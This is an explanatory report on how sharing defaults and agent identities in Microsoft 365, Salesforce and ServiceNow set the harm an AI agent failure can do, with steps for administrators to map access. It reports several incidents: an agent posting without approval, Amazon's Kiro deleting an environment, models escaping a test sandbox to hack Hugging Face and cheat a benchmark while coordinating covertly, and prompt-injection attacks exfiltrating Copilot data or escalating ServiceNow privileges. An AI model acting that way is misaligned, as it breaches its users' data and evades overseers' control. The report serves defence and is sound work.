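# How organizational sharing defaults decide the harm an AI agent failure can do

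## Why the same agent error can be harmless in one company and serious in another

An AI agent is an AI model that takes several steps with tools, such as searching files, editing records or sending mail, to finish a task. Companies run agents inside the business software they already use, and the software determines what each agent can access. An agent failure occurs when an agent does something its user or organization did not want. The harm a failure does depends partly on the agent and partly on how the company has set up its software.

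Suppose two companies use the same agent. When an employee asks for help writing her goals for the next quarter, the agent searches for documents related to her job and wrongly treats a confidential restructuring plan as useful background. In the first company, the plan is in a folder open to all staff, so the employee learns from her draft goals that her job ends in February. In the second company, only five people can open the plan. The agent can find it only when one of them is asking, so the error shows the plan to someone who already knows about it.

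The first company comes from a comedy sketch. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes a video that the technology adviser Kyler Cheatham posted on December 1. An employee named Brenda asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to help with her goals, and Copilot draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". The sketch is fictional, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that agents in many real cases had "revealed material information to employees who should not have had that access". Zenity sells tools for policing agents, and Bargury gave no names or counts in the article. His remark is decent evidence that such leaks happen, but it doesn't show how often.

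### Reach, audience and blast radius

A tenant is one organization's separate space within a shared business service such as Microsoft 365 or Salesforce. An administrator controls the tenant's settings. A permission lets a particular person, group or program do something with particular content, such as open, change or forward it. A default is the value a setting has until someone changes it. Either the vendor or the administrator chooses that value.

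An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send with its current permissions. Its audience is the people who can see what it produces or publishes. The blast radius is the most harm one agent failure could do, given the agent's reach, its audience and the time until someone stops it.

The two companies differ in reach, but audience can undo that difference. Suppose one of the five people with access to the plan in the second company asks the agent for help with her goals, and it posts a draft containing details of the plan to a channel that forty colleagues read. They can now see those details, even though the plan's permissions were tight.

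Agents also tend to have more access than any one job needs. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), organizations typically give an agent a fixed set of tools at setup, and the agent keeps that set for every task. The set covers everything the role might require. An agent that helps its user set goals needs last year's goals and perhaps the team's plan, but it may well be able to open every file its user can, and to send mail.

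### The chance of a failure and the harm it does

An agent's expected harm per task is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that it fails and *H* is the average harm when it does. A more careful model lowers *p*, while tighter permissions mostly lower *H*.

Halving either the probability of a failure, *p*, or its blast radius halves the expected harm, but the two changes are not equivalent. If a company halves *p* and leaves its permissions alone, failures happen less often, but the worst one can still do as much harm as before because the blast radius is the same.

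Working on *H* matters in practice because *p* will not be zero. At a hypothetical rate of one failure per thousand tasks, a company that gives its agents ten thousand tasks a month would have about ten failures. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports survey figures that suggest failures are routine. Only 8% of organizations said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said it happens occasionally or sometimes. Some 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 58% said detection and response take five hours or longer. These numbers are rough because organizations reported them themselves, and many lack a full list of the agents they run. An agent can also exceed its intended permissions without exceeding the ones it holds, if those allow more than anyone meant them to.

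The split between *p* and *H* is useful but imperfect. A setting that keeps an agent from reading strangers' mail can also lower *p*, because it makes the agent harder for strangers to fool. And a model that stopped when it read the words "Don't Share" would have spared Brenda without any change to permissions.

### Three kinds of failure

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, citing internal documents, reported that the agent then posted its own answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer should have gone only to the engineer, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. The answer was wrong, and another employee followed it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at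 Meta* reports that, for nearly two hours, staff without authorization could access systems holding sensitive company and user data, and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody misused any user data.

In these accounts, the agent only published text, and a reader with more access than the agent acted on it. A list of the systems the agent could change would not have revealed this risk, because the harm depended on a reader's access.

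Manipulation is a different problem. In prompt injection, someone places text in content an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text can also pass from one cooperating agent to another. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends an email, which the target need not open. When the target later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email with other material, and the hidden instructions make it send private data to the attacker's server through an image address, a saved file link or code. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and the researchers know of no real attack that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The data could get out because of a flaw in Microsoft's product, which Microsoft had to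 fix, but the data an attacker could have taken depended on what each victim's Copilot could read.

The third kind is misaligned aims, where the agent pursues something its developers or users didn't want. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They had also used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Nobody had tricked the models, and it is hard to call the break-in a mistake.

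Some settings limit the harm whatever causes the failure. A limit on which files an agent can open caps the loss whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed a stranger's email or pursued its own goal. Limits on what it can change or send, limits on who sees its output, a rule that a person must approve certain actions first, and a fast way to switch the agent off also help in all these cases. Other settings are narrower, such as keeping outside email out of the agent's searches, which helps against prompt injection but would not have helped at Meta.

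### Why old permissions became a problem

The first company in the example had been careless for years, presumably, and nothing had happened. Why would an agent change that?

Bargury argues that permission systems were designed when only people used them, on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". An employee might have been able to open a restructuring plan all along, but she would have had to suspect that it existed, guess where it was and click through many folders, which few people bother to do. This friction is less likely to deter agents because, as Bargury puts it, they "don't get frustrated or tired".

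Suppose an employee can open 200,000 files and looks at 50 in a week, more than she normally would. If she picks at random, her chance of opening a particular file is 1 in 4,000. Guessing well would improve her odds, but not enormously. An agent's search covers all 200,000 files on every request and lists the most relevant ones first.

Ordinary search tools had already removed some of the friction that protected secrets from curious employees. Agents make searching faster still, but they can also expose a secret to an employee who wasn't looking for it. Brenda asked only about goals, and the agent retrieved the plan as relevant to her question.

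A 2024 news report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, described IT departments that had selected "allow all" for human resources software because choosing specific users was too much trouble. This caused little difficulty until Copilot gave ordinary employees a way to find what they could already open. More recently, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organizations told the software company CoreView they had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears for confidential data. That figure reflects security leaders' worry, not actual leaks. Nobody in these accounts counted exposures before and after an agent arrived, so the argument that the difficulty of finding files had limited exposure rests on a convincing mechanism and anecdotes.

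### What Microsoft's assurance covers

Microsoft says that Copilot does not bypass anyone's permissions. Its guidance for administrators of SharePoint, where organizations keep shared files in Microsoft 365, states that Copilot only surfaces data "to which individual users have at least view permissions". This accurately describes the design. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* goes further and treats oversharing as entirely a failure of data management that Copilot has only made visible.

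The permissions somebody configured may be very different from what anybody intended. Microsoft acknowledges in the same guidance that the data Copilot uses may include broadly shared files that the user does not know about. Oversharing means that content is open to more people than its owner intended or than need it for their work. Microsoft lists it among the most common risks organizations face when they deploy Copilot.

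Most oversharing inside companies comes from configuration, not malice, according to Minasyan's (2025) Microsoft blog post, *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*. Minasyan's examples include sites open to everyone in the organization, sharing options that default to everyone, and files whose permissions no longer match their site's. The word "public" can also mislead. Anyone in the organization can search a "public" SharePoint site, as Microsoft explains in a training video, and Copilot can search it on their behalf. An employee who saves a salary file to such a site has shared it with the whole company, perhaps without noticing.

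So the assurance means only that Copilot will apply the tenant's permissions, whether they are good or bad. It also depends on the controls working, and in February 2026 a code error let Copilot summarize some confidential emails despite policies that should have blocked it. The assurance does not cover every agent, either. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on the organization's own credentials, so a user can obtain material through them that she could not open herself.

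### How far settings decide the harm

This suggests that once an agent has failed, the organization's settings, many of them defaults, largely determine how much harm follows. The two companies were invented to illustrate this, so they fit it more neatly than real incidents do.

In December 2025 a tool at Amazon's cloud division went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report. Amazon instead blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

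Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the role's permissions rather than the agent. But both contributed to the outage. The agent was wrong to delete the environment, and the role's permissions allowed that error to take down a live system. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, is a change to the settings. This supports the thesis that an organization's defaults decide how much harm an agent's error can do. The choice of agent may still have mattered, since a different one with the same role might have tried a smaller repair first.

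A more serious doubt is whether settings can limit a capable agent, which may find a way around a permission or use one permission to change another. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of this. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three organizations during internal evaluations, after exploiting weaknesses in their test environments. A Meta model exploited a security vulnerability after an outside testing company mistakenly gave it internet access.

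The Meta case supports both sides. A wrong setting made the incident possible, but the model then did something that no setting required. All of these incidents also took place in cybersecurity tests, which are very different from drafting goals, so they are better evidence of what such models can do than of what office agents usually do. But the companies involved know their own models better than any customer will, and the limits they set still failed.

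In October 2026, Microsoft announced features that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). Unlike file permissions, these controls respond to an agent's behavior, but they are still settings that somebody has to configure.

The disagreement is about how often an agent doing ordinary office work obtains access that nobody gave it. A list of the agent's permissions and its audience comes close to describing the worst harm it can do if this is rare, but may understate that harm if it is common.

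## Mapping what an agent can read

An agent such as Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, so it can read whatever that person can open. Few employees could list all of this from memory, since they know mainly the files they use. An administrator can compile most of the list from the tenant's settings, although no single report contains everything. If an agent runs with someone else's permissions, the list needs to cover what that other person or account can open.

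### Listing one employee's access

A good person to start with is an ordinary employee who has been at the company for some years and has changed jobs there at least once. Such people keep the access from their old position "for a while", as Petri puts it, and then the IT department loses track. A new hire is a useful comparison because she has joined no projects and received no links, so nearly everything she can open is open to all staff.

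In Microsoft 365, the administrator can then take these steps:

1. Run the organization-wide permissions report in the SharePoint admin center. For each site, it counts the people with access, the grants to all-staff groups and the sharing links.
2. Run the report on site permissions for the chosen employee, once for SharePoint and once for OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files.
3. Add the files and folders that somebody has shared with an all-staff group.
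4. Add the files behind sharing links that the employee has opened. These join the items "shared with" her.
5. Add her mailbox, chats and calendar, plus any other system the agent can search.
6. From a test account with the same group memberships, ask the agent about salaries, restructuring and passwords, and check whether each file it draws on is on the list.

The report on a single employee provides most of the information needed. According to Microsoft, it lists every site she can access, whether she can access the whole site or only some items, and whether her access is direct or through a group. Suppose the row for an old finance site shows no site-level access, 3 items shared with her directly and 1,100 that she can open through a group. Somebody chose to share the 3 items with her, but the other 1,100 came with a group membership, perhaps one from her previous job, so those are the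 ones to review.

Microsoft's *MC1197128* (2025), a notice to administrators, dates this report's release to December 2025 and January 2026, so a company that reviewed its permissions before then probably worked without it. Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* says the first organization-wide run, which has to come before any report on one person, can take up to five days. The data can be 48 hours old, and an administrator can rerun either report only once every 30 days.

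Administrators may also need to list what agents other than Copilot can read. Microsoft reports that customers increasingly connect other companies' AI tools to their SharePoint files. Microsoft competes with those companies and has a commercial reason to point out the risk, but an administrator should still find out which tools staff have connected.

### How a whole site opens to everyone

SharePoint keeps files in sites, each usually belonging to a team, project or department. According to Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience*, permission to a site, or to the group or team behind it, covers all of the site's content. One setting can therefore give access to thousands of files.

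The site privacy setting does this most easily. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Johnson, 2026) describes how it works inside Microsoft's tenant. Nobody outside the group can access a private site until someone shares something or changes the permissions. If the site is public, anyone in the organization can join the group and search the content.

A public site is open because its permissions include a group called "Everyone except external users", which automatically contains every employee and leaves out guests from other organizations. (A separate group, "Everyone", includes guests too.) Lengelle, writing in Microsoft's community documentation, switched a team from private to public and found that SharePoint had added "Everyone except external users" to the site's permissions, with the right to edit. The member list stayed the same, so an owner who checked only that list would have missed the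 change.

People can also grant this group access directly to a site, a folder or a single file. Either way, Copilot can use the content immediately. In a discussion under an event notice by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee confirmed that Copilot returns such content to anyone in the organization unless an administrator has specifically restricted its discovery. Users don't need to receive a link or know that the file exists.

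Microsoft's organization-wide report can hide this. Its main figure for each site is the number of people with access, and a grant to "Everyone except external users" doesn't automatically raise that number. Microsoft classes the grant as "potential exposure", which becomes actual exposure only when people access the content. That may be reasonable for a person browsing folders, but it is misleading for an agent that searches all of them on every request. In a company of 3,000 people, a site with 12 members and an all-staff grant may appear in the report with 12 users. Microsoft ranks sites by this number to show where to start cleaning up, so a company that follows the ranking could leave its most exposed site until last.

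The report counts grants to "Everyone except external users" in a separate column, which an administrator should also sort by. Until recently, administrators could trace these grants only to a site. Microsoft's *MC1450131* (2026) announced another report, released in August 2026, that lists the individual files and folders open to either all-staff group. This new report covers most of step 3 above.

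### Files with different permissions from their site

Permissions normally pass down from a site to its libraries, then to folders and files. A file or folder can also stop inheriting and have its own permissions, which administrators call broken inheritance. This may protect a confidential file on a busy site, or it may widen access, as in Petri's example of a folder with a broader audience than the restricted library that contains it.

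The organization-wide report counts items with unique permissions, but it counts protected and exposed files together. Ordinary sharing also raises the count. The consultancy SSW notes that an organization-wide link gives the file unique permissions. A high count is a reason to look at a site, but it is a poor measure of how exposed the site is.

What decides whether a particular person can read a file is the sum of all the ways in. Microsoft's *MC1454378* (2026), another notice to administrators, describes effective access as the most permissive combination of direct, inherited, group and link permissions. In set notation, the readers of a file are

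*D* ∪ *I* ∪ *G* ∪ *L*

where *D* is the people somebody has named on the file, *I* those who inherit access from its folder or site, *G* the members of groups with access, and *L* those with access through a link. Each route can add readers, and none can remove the readers that another route has added. If *D* is five people in human resources and *G* includes "Everyone except external users", the whole company can read the file. The care that somebody took over the five names makes no difference.

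Confirming that a file is private means checking every route to it, because one broad permission is enough to expose it. Old links make this harder. Shadow AI Watch, a site that covers AI risks in organizations, cites a 2025 discussion on Microsoft's forums about a parent folder link that still opened subfolders after someone had broken permission inheritance. To find where the access came from, an administrator would have to check each parent folder by hand.

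### What a sharing link gives an agent

A sharing link is a web address that can give permission to open a file or folder. The table combines Microsoft's description of what links do in Copilot with its guide for ordinary users, *Sharing files, folders, and list items*. The guide now calls specific-people links "People you choose".

| Link type | Who can open the file with it | When Copilot can find the file |
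|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Anyone who has the link, without signing in | Once the person asking has opened the link |
| People in your organization | Any signed-in member of the tenant who has the link, but not guests | Once the person asking has opened the link, or at once if the system has redeemed it for them |
| Specific people | Only the people or groups the sender names | At once, for everyone named |
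| People with existing access | Only people who could already open the file | No change |

An organization-wide link works for every member of the tenant who has it. For an agent, it is very different from a grant to "Everyone except external users", because the link puts the file in a person's search results and makes it available to them through Copilot only once that person redeems it, normally by clicking on it.

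An independent test is consistent with Microsoft's description. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a test in which a Word document about a fictional camera, the Bunsen BX7, was shared through an organization-wide link. When the tester asked about the camera from a second account, Copilot gave only generic text about digital cameras. After the tester opened the link from that account and asked again, Copilot found the document and listed it as a source. The test covered one file in one tenant in 2024, but any administrator can repeat it in a few minutes with a made-up product name.

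Microsoft has since documented an important exception. When someone sends an organization-wide link from SharePoint's or OneDrive's web pages, in an Outlook email or in a Teams chat, the system automatically redeems it for up to 100 individual recipients. It does not do this for links sent to a group or posted in a Teams channel. If a payroll manager emails a link to 60 colleagues by name, all 60 can then find the file through Copilot, including those who never open the email. If the manager instead posts the link in a channel with the same 60 people, only those who click it can find the file through Copilot.

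This may explain a passing remark in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) that company-wide links "automatically make information available to Copilot", which otherwise conflicts with Microsoft's account. The remark is too strong as a statement about every employee, and the same site's earlier test contradicts it. It is now largely correct for people who receive the link by name.

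The label "Specific people" can also mislead, because a sender may name a security group, which is a list of accounts that an administrator maintains. If the group has 2,000 members, Copilot can find the file for all of them. An organization-wide link that 15 people have opened lets far fewer people's agents find the file, even though more people could use the link. Johnson, who works at Microsoft, likewise advises that organization-wide links are "better than large" security groups. Microsoft's own sites default to organization-wide links even for material labeled confidential, and switch to specific people only for highly confidential material.

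In October 2026 Microsoft also began introducing the "hero link", a single main link for each file or folder, and it planned to finish by the end of November. By default the hero link works only for people already added to the file, so copying it gives nobody new access. Users can widen it to the organization or, where policy allows, to anyone. Microsoft says that existing links will keep working, so the new default does not undo years of old sharing. The notice does not explain when Copilot can find a file behind a widened hero link, but the made-up camera would be a good way to find out.

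### How Salesforce decides access

Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records, requires a person to pass several permission checks in order and blocks her if she fails any of them, whereas in SharePoint one permission is generally enough to give her access.

Salesforce published *Protecting Your Data* (2026) in response to a data-theft campaign against badly configured customer websites. It describes four layers of checks. Object access controls which types of record a person can see, such as contacts or support cases. Record access controls which individual contacts or cases they can see. Field-level security controls which parts of a record are visible, such as a phone number or a description. Masking can obscure a sensitive value even when the rest of the record is readable.

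Suppose a customer service employee asks an agent to summarize complaints about a product, and the company has 40,000 support cases. She needs cases for her job, so the object layer gives her access to them. If records are open to all staff, the agent can search all 40,000. If they are private, it might be able to search the 300 she owns and another 1,200 that a rule shares with her team. If the company has also hidden the description field from her, the agent gets those 1,500 cases without the text of the complaints.

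The difference between 40,000 and 1,500 comes from the organization-wide default, which determines, for each object, which records people can see before any exceptions are made. When the default is Private, people can see other people's records only if something else, such as a sharing rule, gives them access. An administrator who finds the default set to Private therefore still has to read the sharing rules.

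Salesforce has a separate sharing default for external users and tells customers to set it to Private for every object. External users include the guest user, the identity shared by visitors who have not logged in. Under the recommended settings, the guest user can read a record only if a sharing rule allows it. An agent that answers questions on a public website may well run as the guest user, and then the list of what it can read has to start with that user's permissions instead of an employee's.

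The layered design is safer in one respect, since a mistake in one layer does no harm if another layer still blocks access. But some layers have to be open for people to do their jobs, so the data is protected only by the rest. Fields take the most work to check. Salesforce warns that no automated check exists for guest users' field permissions, so somebody has to review them one by one. It suggests starting with contact details and the subject and description of support cases. Descriptions need particular attention when an agent can read them, because staff may have typed anything there and nobody can tell what from the field's name.

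### Defaults as vendors ship them

Someone who has never changed a setting may not have the vendor's current default, because vendors change their defaults and tenants can keep older ones.

The type of link that SharePoint offers first varies between organizations. The University of Tennessee's *OneDrive and SharePoint Online Link Sharing* records that in November 2020 the university changed its default from "Anyone with the link" to specific people, and from editing to viewing. The University of Tsukuba's *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023) describes a change from a link that lets anyone who has it edit the file to one that works only for people who already have access. SSW, however, says that the default is usually people in the organization. These accounts can all be right. Microsoft explains that if an administrator has made "Anyone" the default but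 a site does not allow such links, SharePoint offers the organization-wide link there instead. Finding out which link staff in a particular tenant see therefore requires checking that tenant.

The table gives settings for which Microsoft and Salesforce describe the default, along with the older SharePoint link, where it varies.

| Setting | Value as shipped | Who can change it | Effect on an agent |
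|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and OneDrive: sharing outside the organization | Anyone | SharePoint administrator; individual sites can be stricter | Staff can create links that need no sign-in, but Copilot finds the file only for people who have opened the link |
| SharePoint and OneDrive: audience of the hero link | Only people added | Administrator, for each site or OneDrive; users can widen a link | Copying the link does not extend anyone's search |
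| SharePoint and OneDrive: older sharing links | Varies with the tenant and the site | SharePoint administrator | An organization-wide link sent to named colleagues can make the file findable at once |
| Salesforce customer sites: members' real names | Visible to other members | Salesforce administrator | An agent working for one member could read the names of others |
| Salesforce customer sites: masking of personal details in user records | Depends on when the organization turned masking on | Salesforce administrator | In tenants from before spring 2022, an agent might read addresses and mobile numbers |

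The hero link's default is narrow, but administrators cannot yet set it for the whole tenant, and users can still widen a link. The older default link settings and expiry rules don't apply to hero links, so a company that tightened its link settings in 2024 needs to check again.

An administrator can fill in the same columns for other products, starting with who can open a new file's link by default in Google Drive and who can read and search public channels in Slack.

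### How common oversharing is

The most widely quoted figures come from Varonis and Concentric AI. Both companies sell software that finds and fixes oversharing, so they benefit when the problem looks large.

Shadow AI Watch reports that Varonis analyzed 717 organizations and found that the average one had more than 27,000 active sharing links in Microsoft 365, about half of them open to every employee. Varonis also found that 10% of cloud data was exposed to all staff. Concentric AI analyzed more than 550 million records and found that the average organization overshared 16% of its business-critical data, or about 802,000 files.

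These percentages measure different things. Varonis's 10% is the share of all cloud data that every employee can reach. Concentric AI's 16% is a share of business-critical data, and someone had to judge which files are critical and who ought to see them. If 802,000 files are 16% of the total, the average organization has about 5 million business-critical files, so either these are very large organizations or the definition of "critical" is broad. Shadow AI Watch does not explain how either company chose its sample. If the organizations were customers, or had asked for an assessment because they were worried, they may have had worse permissions than most.

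Link counts can overstate what an agent can find, because Copilot finds a file shared through a company-wide link only for people who have redeemed the link. Half of the 27,000 links, or about 13,500, work for every employee. In a company of 3,000 people, if each link led to one file and everyone could find every file through Copilot, there would be 40.5 million pairs of a person and a file. If only 20 people had redeemed each link, there would be 270,000 pairs, or 150 times fewer. The 20 is a guess, and the number would be higher at a company that often emails links to long lists of named people. Grants to "Everyone except external users" need no such correction.

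Oversharing seems to be common. Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, give much the same causes for it as Minasyan's earlier post, and few companies are likely to have none of them. It is much less certain how much overshared content an agent can find in a particular tenant, and the tenant's own reports are a better guide to that than either vendor's average.

### How one salary file reaches the wrong reader

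Priya works in human resources at a company of 3,000 people. She creates a spreadsheet of everyone's pay and saves it on her team's site. The site is set to private and the file inherits its permissions, so the six team members can open it.

She copies the file's link and sends it to a manager who is helping with the pay review. The hero link still has its default setting, which lets in only people who have been added to the file, and nobody has added the manager. He gets an error message and complains.

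To help, a colleague who owns the site changes its privacy from private to public. SharePoint adds "Everyone except external users" to the site's permissions, which the spreadsheet inherits. The manager's link now works and everyone is satisfied, but all 3,000 employees can also open the spreadsheet, and probably edit it. Nobody has touched the file itself, and the team's member list still shows six people.

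Two weeks later Tom, a warehouse supervisor, asks Copilot how supervisors' pay is set. Copilot searches with Tom's permissions, which now cover the spreadsheet, and answers with his colleagues' salaries. Tom has never heard of the site, and nobody has sent him a link. If Priya's colleague had added the manager to the file by name, only seven people would have had access to it, and Copilot could not have found it for Tom.

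## Finding whose permissions an agent uses and what it can do with them

Copilot found the salary file for Tom because it searched with Tom's permissions. Many agents use different permissions. A colleague may have built the agent and connected it to her own accounts, or the agent may have its own account. In either case, a list of what Tom can open doesn't reliably show what the agent will open for him. Some agents can also change records, delete them or send mail, so a company that has checked only what its agents can read will miss the failures that destroy data.

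### The four identities

An agent's identity is the account whose permissions the business software checks when the agent acts. The account may belong to the person making the request, to the person who built the agent or to the agent itself. An outside vendor may also act through access that an employee once approved.

An agent that acts as the person asking gives her no access she didn't already have. ServiceNow, which makes help desk software, does this by default and calls it "dynamic user", according to its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The same agent can therefore reach little when a new hire runs it and much more when a system administrator does. Some products let a company give the agent fewer permissions than the user has. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a way to do this in Snowflake's data service, and ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents*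 describes a list of the roles an agent may inherit. If an administrator holds ten roles and an agent that summarizes tickets needs one, the company can use the list to withhold the other nine.

An agent that uses maker credentials runs with the permissions of the person who built it, so everyone who can run it gains the maker's access to the services she connected. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners. One, who works in healthcare, gave the hypothetical example of a colleague with access to protected health information (PHI). If the colleague builds an agent and shares it, the practitioner said, "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent". Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, but Microsoft describes the same mechanism in its guide for administrators of Copilot Studio, its product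 for building agents with little or no programming.

Suppose a nurse manager who can open 8,000 patient records builds an agent to answer questions about appointments. She shares it with 60 reception and billing staff, 15 of whom are already allowed to open the records. The other 45 now have access to them through the agent. An administrator who checks permissions in the records system won't find these 45 people listed, because the agent uses the nurse manager's account.

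An agent can also have a service account, which belongs to no person. Again, everyone who can run the agent gains whatever the account can open. So does an attacker who takes over one ordinary employee's account, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* points out. In ServiceNow's version, called an "AI user", the agent receives all the roles assigned to that user, and role masking cannot narrow them. Unlike maker credentials, a service account doesn't gain access when somebody gets promoted, and it can be limited to what one job requires if an administrator sets it up that way.

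When an employee clicks "Allow" to give an outside vendor access to her account, the vendor's software receives a token, a digital key that lets it act on her account without her password. The vendor can now reach data it couldn't before, and so can anyone who steals the token. Depending on the service, the token may keep working for months after she has forgotten about it.

### The confused deputy problem

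A confused deputy is a program that has permissions its user lacks and can be led to use them on that user's behalf. The nurse manager's agent is one, because when a receptionist asks it about a patient, the records system checks whether the nurse manager may open the record. She may, so the system returns it, and nothing checks whether the receptionist may open it.

Let *A* be everything the agent can read or do with the identity it uses, and *R*(*x*) everything that person *x* can already read or do. Someone who can direct the agent gains at most

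*A* − *R*(*x*)

which is whatever the agent can do and she cannot. With maker credentials this may be 8,000 patient records. If the agent acts as the person asking, *A* is no larger than *R*(*x*) and she gains nothing.

Using the asker's permissions still leaves a risk, because anyone who writes text the agent reads may be able to direct it. If a stranger *w* emails an employee *u*, and *u*'s agent follows an instruction hidden in the email, the stranger could gain up to *R*(*u*) − *R*(*w*), or nearly everything the employee has. The agent is again a confused deputy, now with the employee's permissions. This is an upper limit, because the agent may not follow the instruction, and the stranger needs a way to receive the result or profit from the action.

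Giving an agent the asker's permissions therefore protects a company from curious staff much better than from prompt injection. It also means that an agent reading untrusted text is most dangerous when the person running it has the most access.

### What "default" means for maker credentials

Microsoft's statements about the default are confusing. In a February 2026 article on agent misconfigurations, Microsoft says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default. It also says that makers may use their own credentials for convenience because this is "the default setting of certain tools", which it doesn't name. In the administrators' guide, Microsoft warns that both kinds of credentials are enabled by default.

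Distinguishing a tool's default credentials from those its maker can choose resolves much of the conflict. A new tool in Copilot Studio normally starts with the end user's credentials. The maker can switch to her own unless an administrator has forbidden it, and Copilot Studio warns her when she does. The unnamed "certain tools" remain an exception, so an administrator has to check the setting on each tool.

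Makers switch agents to their own credentials for ordinary reasons. Duffy (2026), posting on a Microsoft forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow data through a Copilot agent. Duffy had read-only access to the data and thought that was enough. A coworker eventually pointed out the option for maker-provided credentials under the tool's "Additional Details", and selecting it worked. This may have been harmless, but Duffy was in effect deciding who in the company could read that data.

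Administrators can now block makers from building agents that run on the maker's own credentials. According to a Microsoft notice on Itelio's website, this control has a general release date of August 25, 2026 and is off by default. Unless an administrator turns it on, makers can still share their access through agents.

Administrators have good reason not to switch the control on everywhere, because it breaks agents that run without a user. It immediately requires the end user to sign in for every tool of every agent in the affected environment. An agent that processes invoices at two in the morning fails because no user is there to sign in. Microsoft suggests using the restriction where agents handle sensitive data and many people share them.

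For the rest, Microsoft recommends the maker's credentials only when access is implicit or the risk is low, as with a weather forecast or a support team's phone number. When only some people should see the data, it recommends the user's credentials. A maker could ask whether she would let all the agent's users read everything the tool can return. If she wouldn't, the tool shouldn't run on her credentials.

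### Ten misconfigurations and their causes

Microsoft's February article lists ten misconfigurations that its security staff repeatedly find in customers' agents. Nine of them fit under five causes.

| Cause | Misconfigurations on Microsoft's list | What gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared too widely | Agents shared with the whole organization or large groups | The number of people who can direct the agent |
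| No login required | Agents that work without authentication | The same number, which now includes anyone with the link |
| Maker credentials and other borrowed access | Agents that run as their maker; passwords or keys written into the agent | The agent's reach |
| Outbound mail and other ways out | Email to outside addresses or to recipients the agent picks; web requests that bypass approved connectors | The audience |
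| No owner | Agents whose owner has left; unused agents and connections; connected tools that nobody maintains | The time until someone notices a failure |

The "connected tools" in the last row use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Microsoft warns that makers copy these tools from one agent to another, or leave them active when they are no longer needed.

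The tenth misconfiguration is an agent without instructions. Microsoft says such an agent drifts from its purpose more easily and is easier to manipulate. Better instructions mainly lower the chance of a failure, *p*, whereas the other nine misconfigurations mostly affect how much harm a failure can do.

These faults are much worse in combination. Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent. A member of the support team connects it to an internal database and turns off authentication because she plans to share it only internally. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems. If it also uses her credentials, anyone who gets the link can query the database with her access. If the agent instead required a login and used each person's own credentials, sharing it with the whole company would do little harm, though more people could trigger its actions by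 accident.

Microsoft still finds Copilot Studio agents that don't require a login, even though the platform turns authentication on by default and warns any maker who removes it. One explanation Microsoft gives is that makers turned authentication off for testing. Administrators can forbid agents without authentication. Microsoft says that if a published agent violates a new authentication policy, it stops responding to users until someone fixes it.

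Microsoft gives no counts for any of the ten problems, and the article promotes searches in Defender, a security product Microsoft sells. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but an administrator can't use it to judge which problem she is most likely to have.

### ServiceNow agents that can call one another

An agent's reach depends on its own identity and tools, and on the tools of any other agents it can ask for help.

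In November 2025 the security company AppOmni documented this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Three settings allowed agents to find and call one another, and all three were on by default:

- The language model supported agent discovery. This was true of both models a customer could choose for conversations.
- ServiceNow put agents in the same team when someone published them to the same chat assistant.
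- ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, tested the result with a low-privileged account that could create help desk tickets but couldn't read other people's. He used prompt injection to get the contents of a ticket the account had no permission to open. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed information out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

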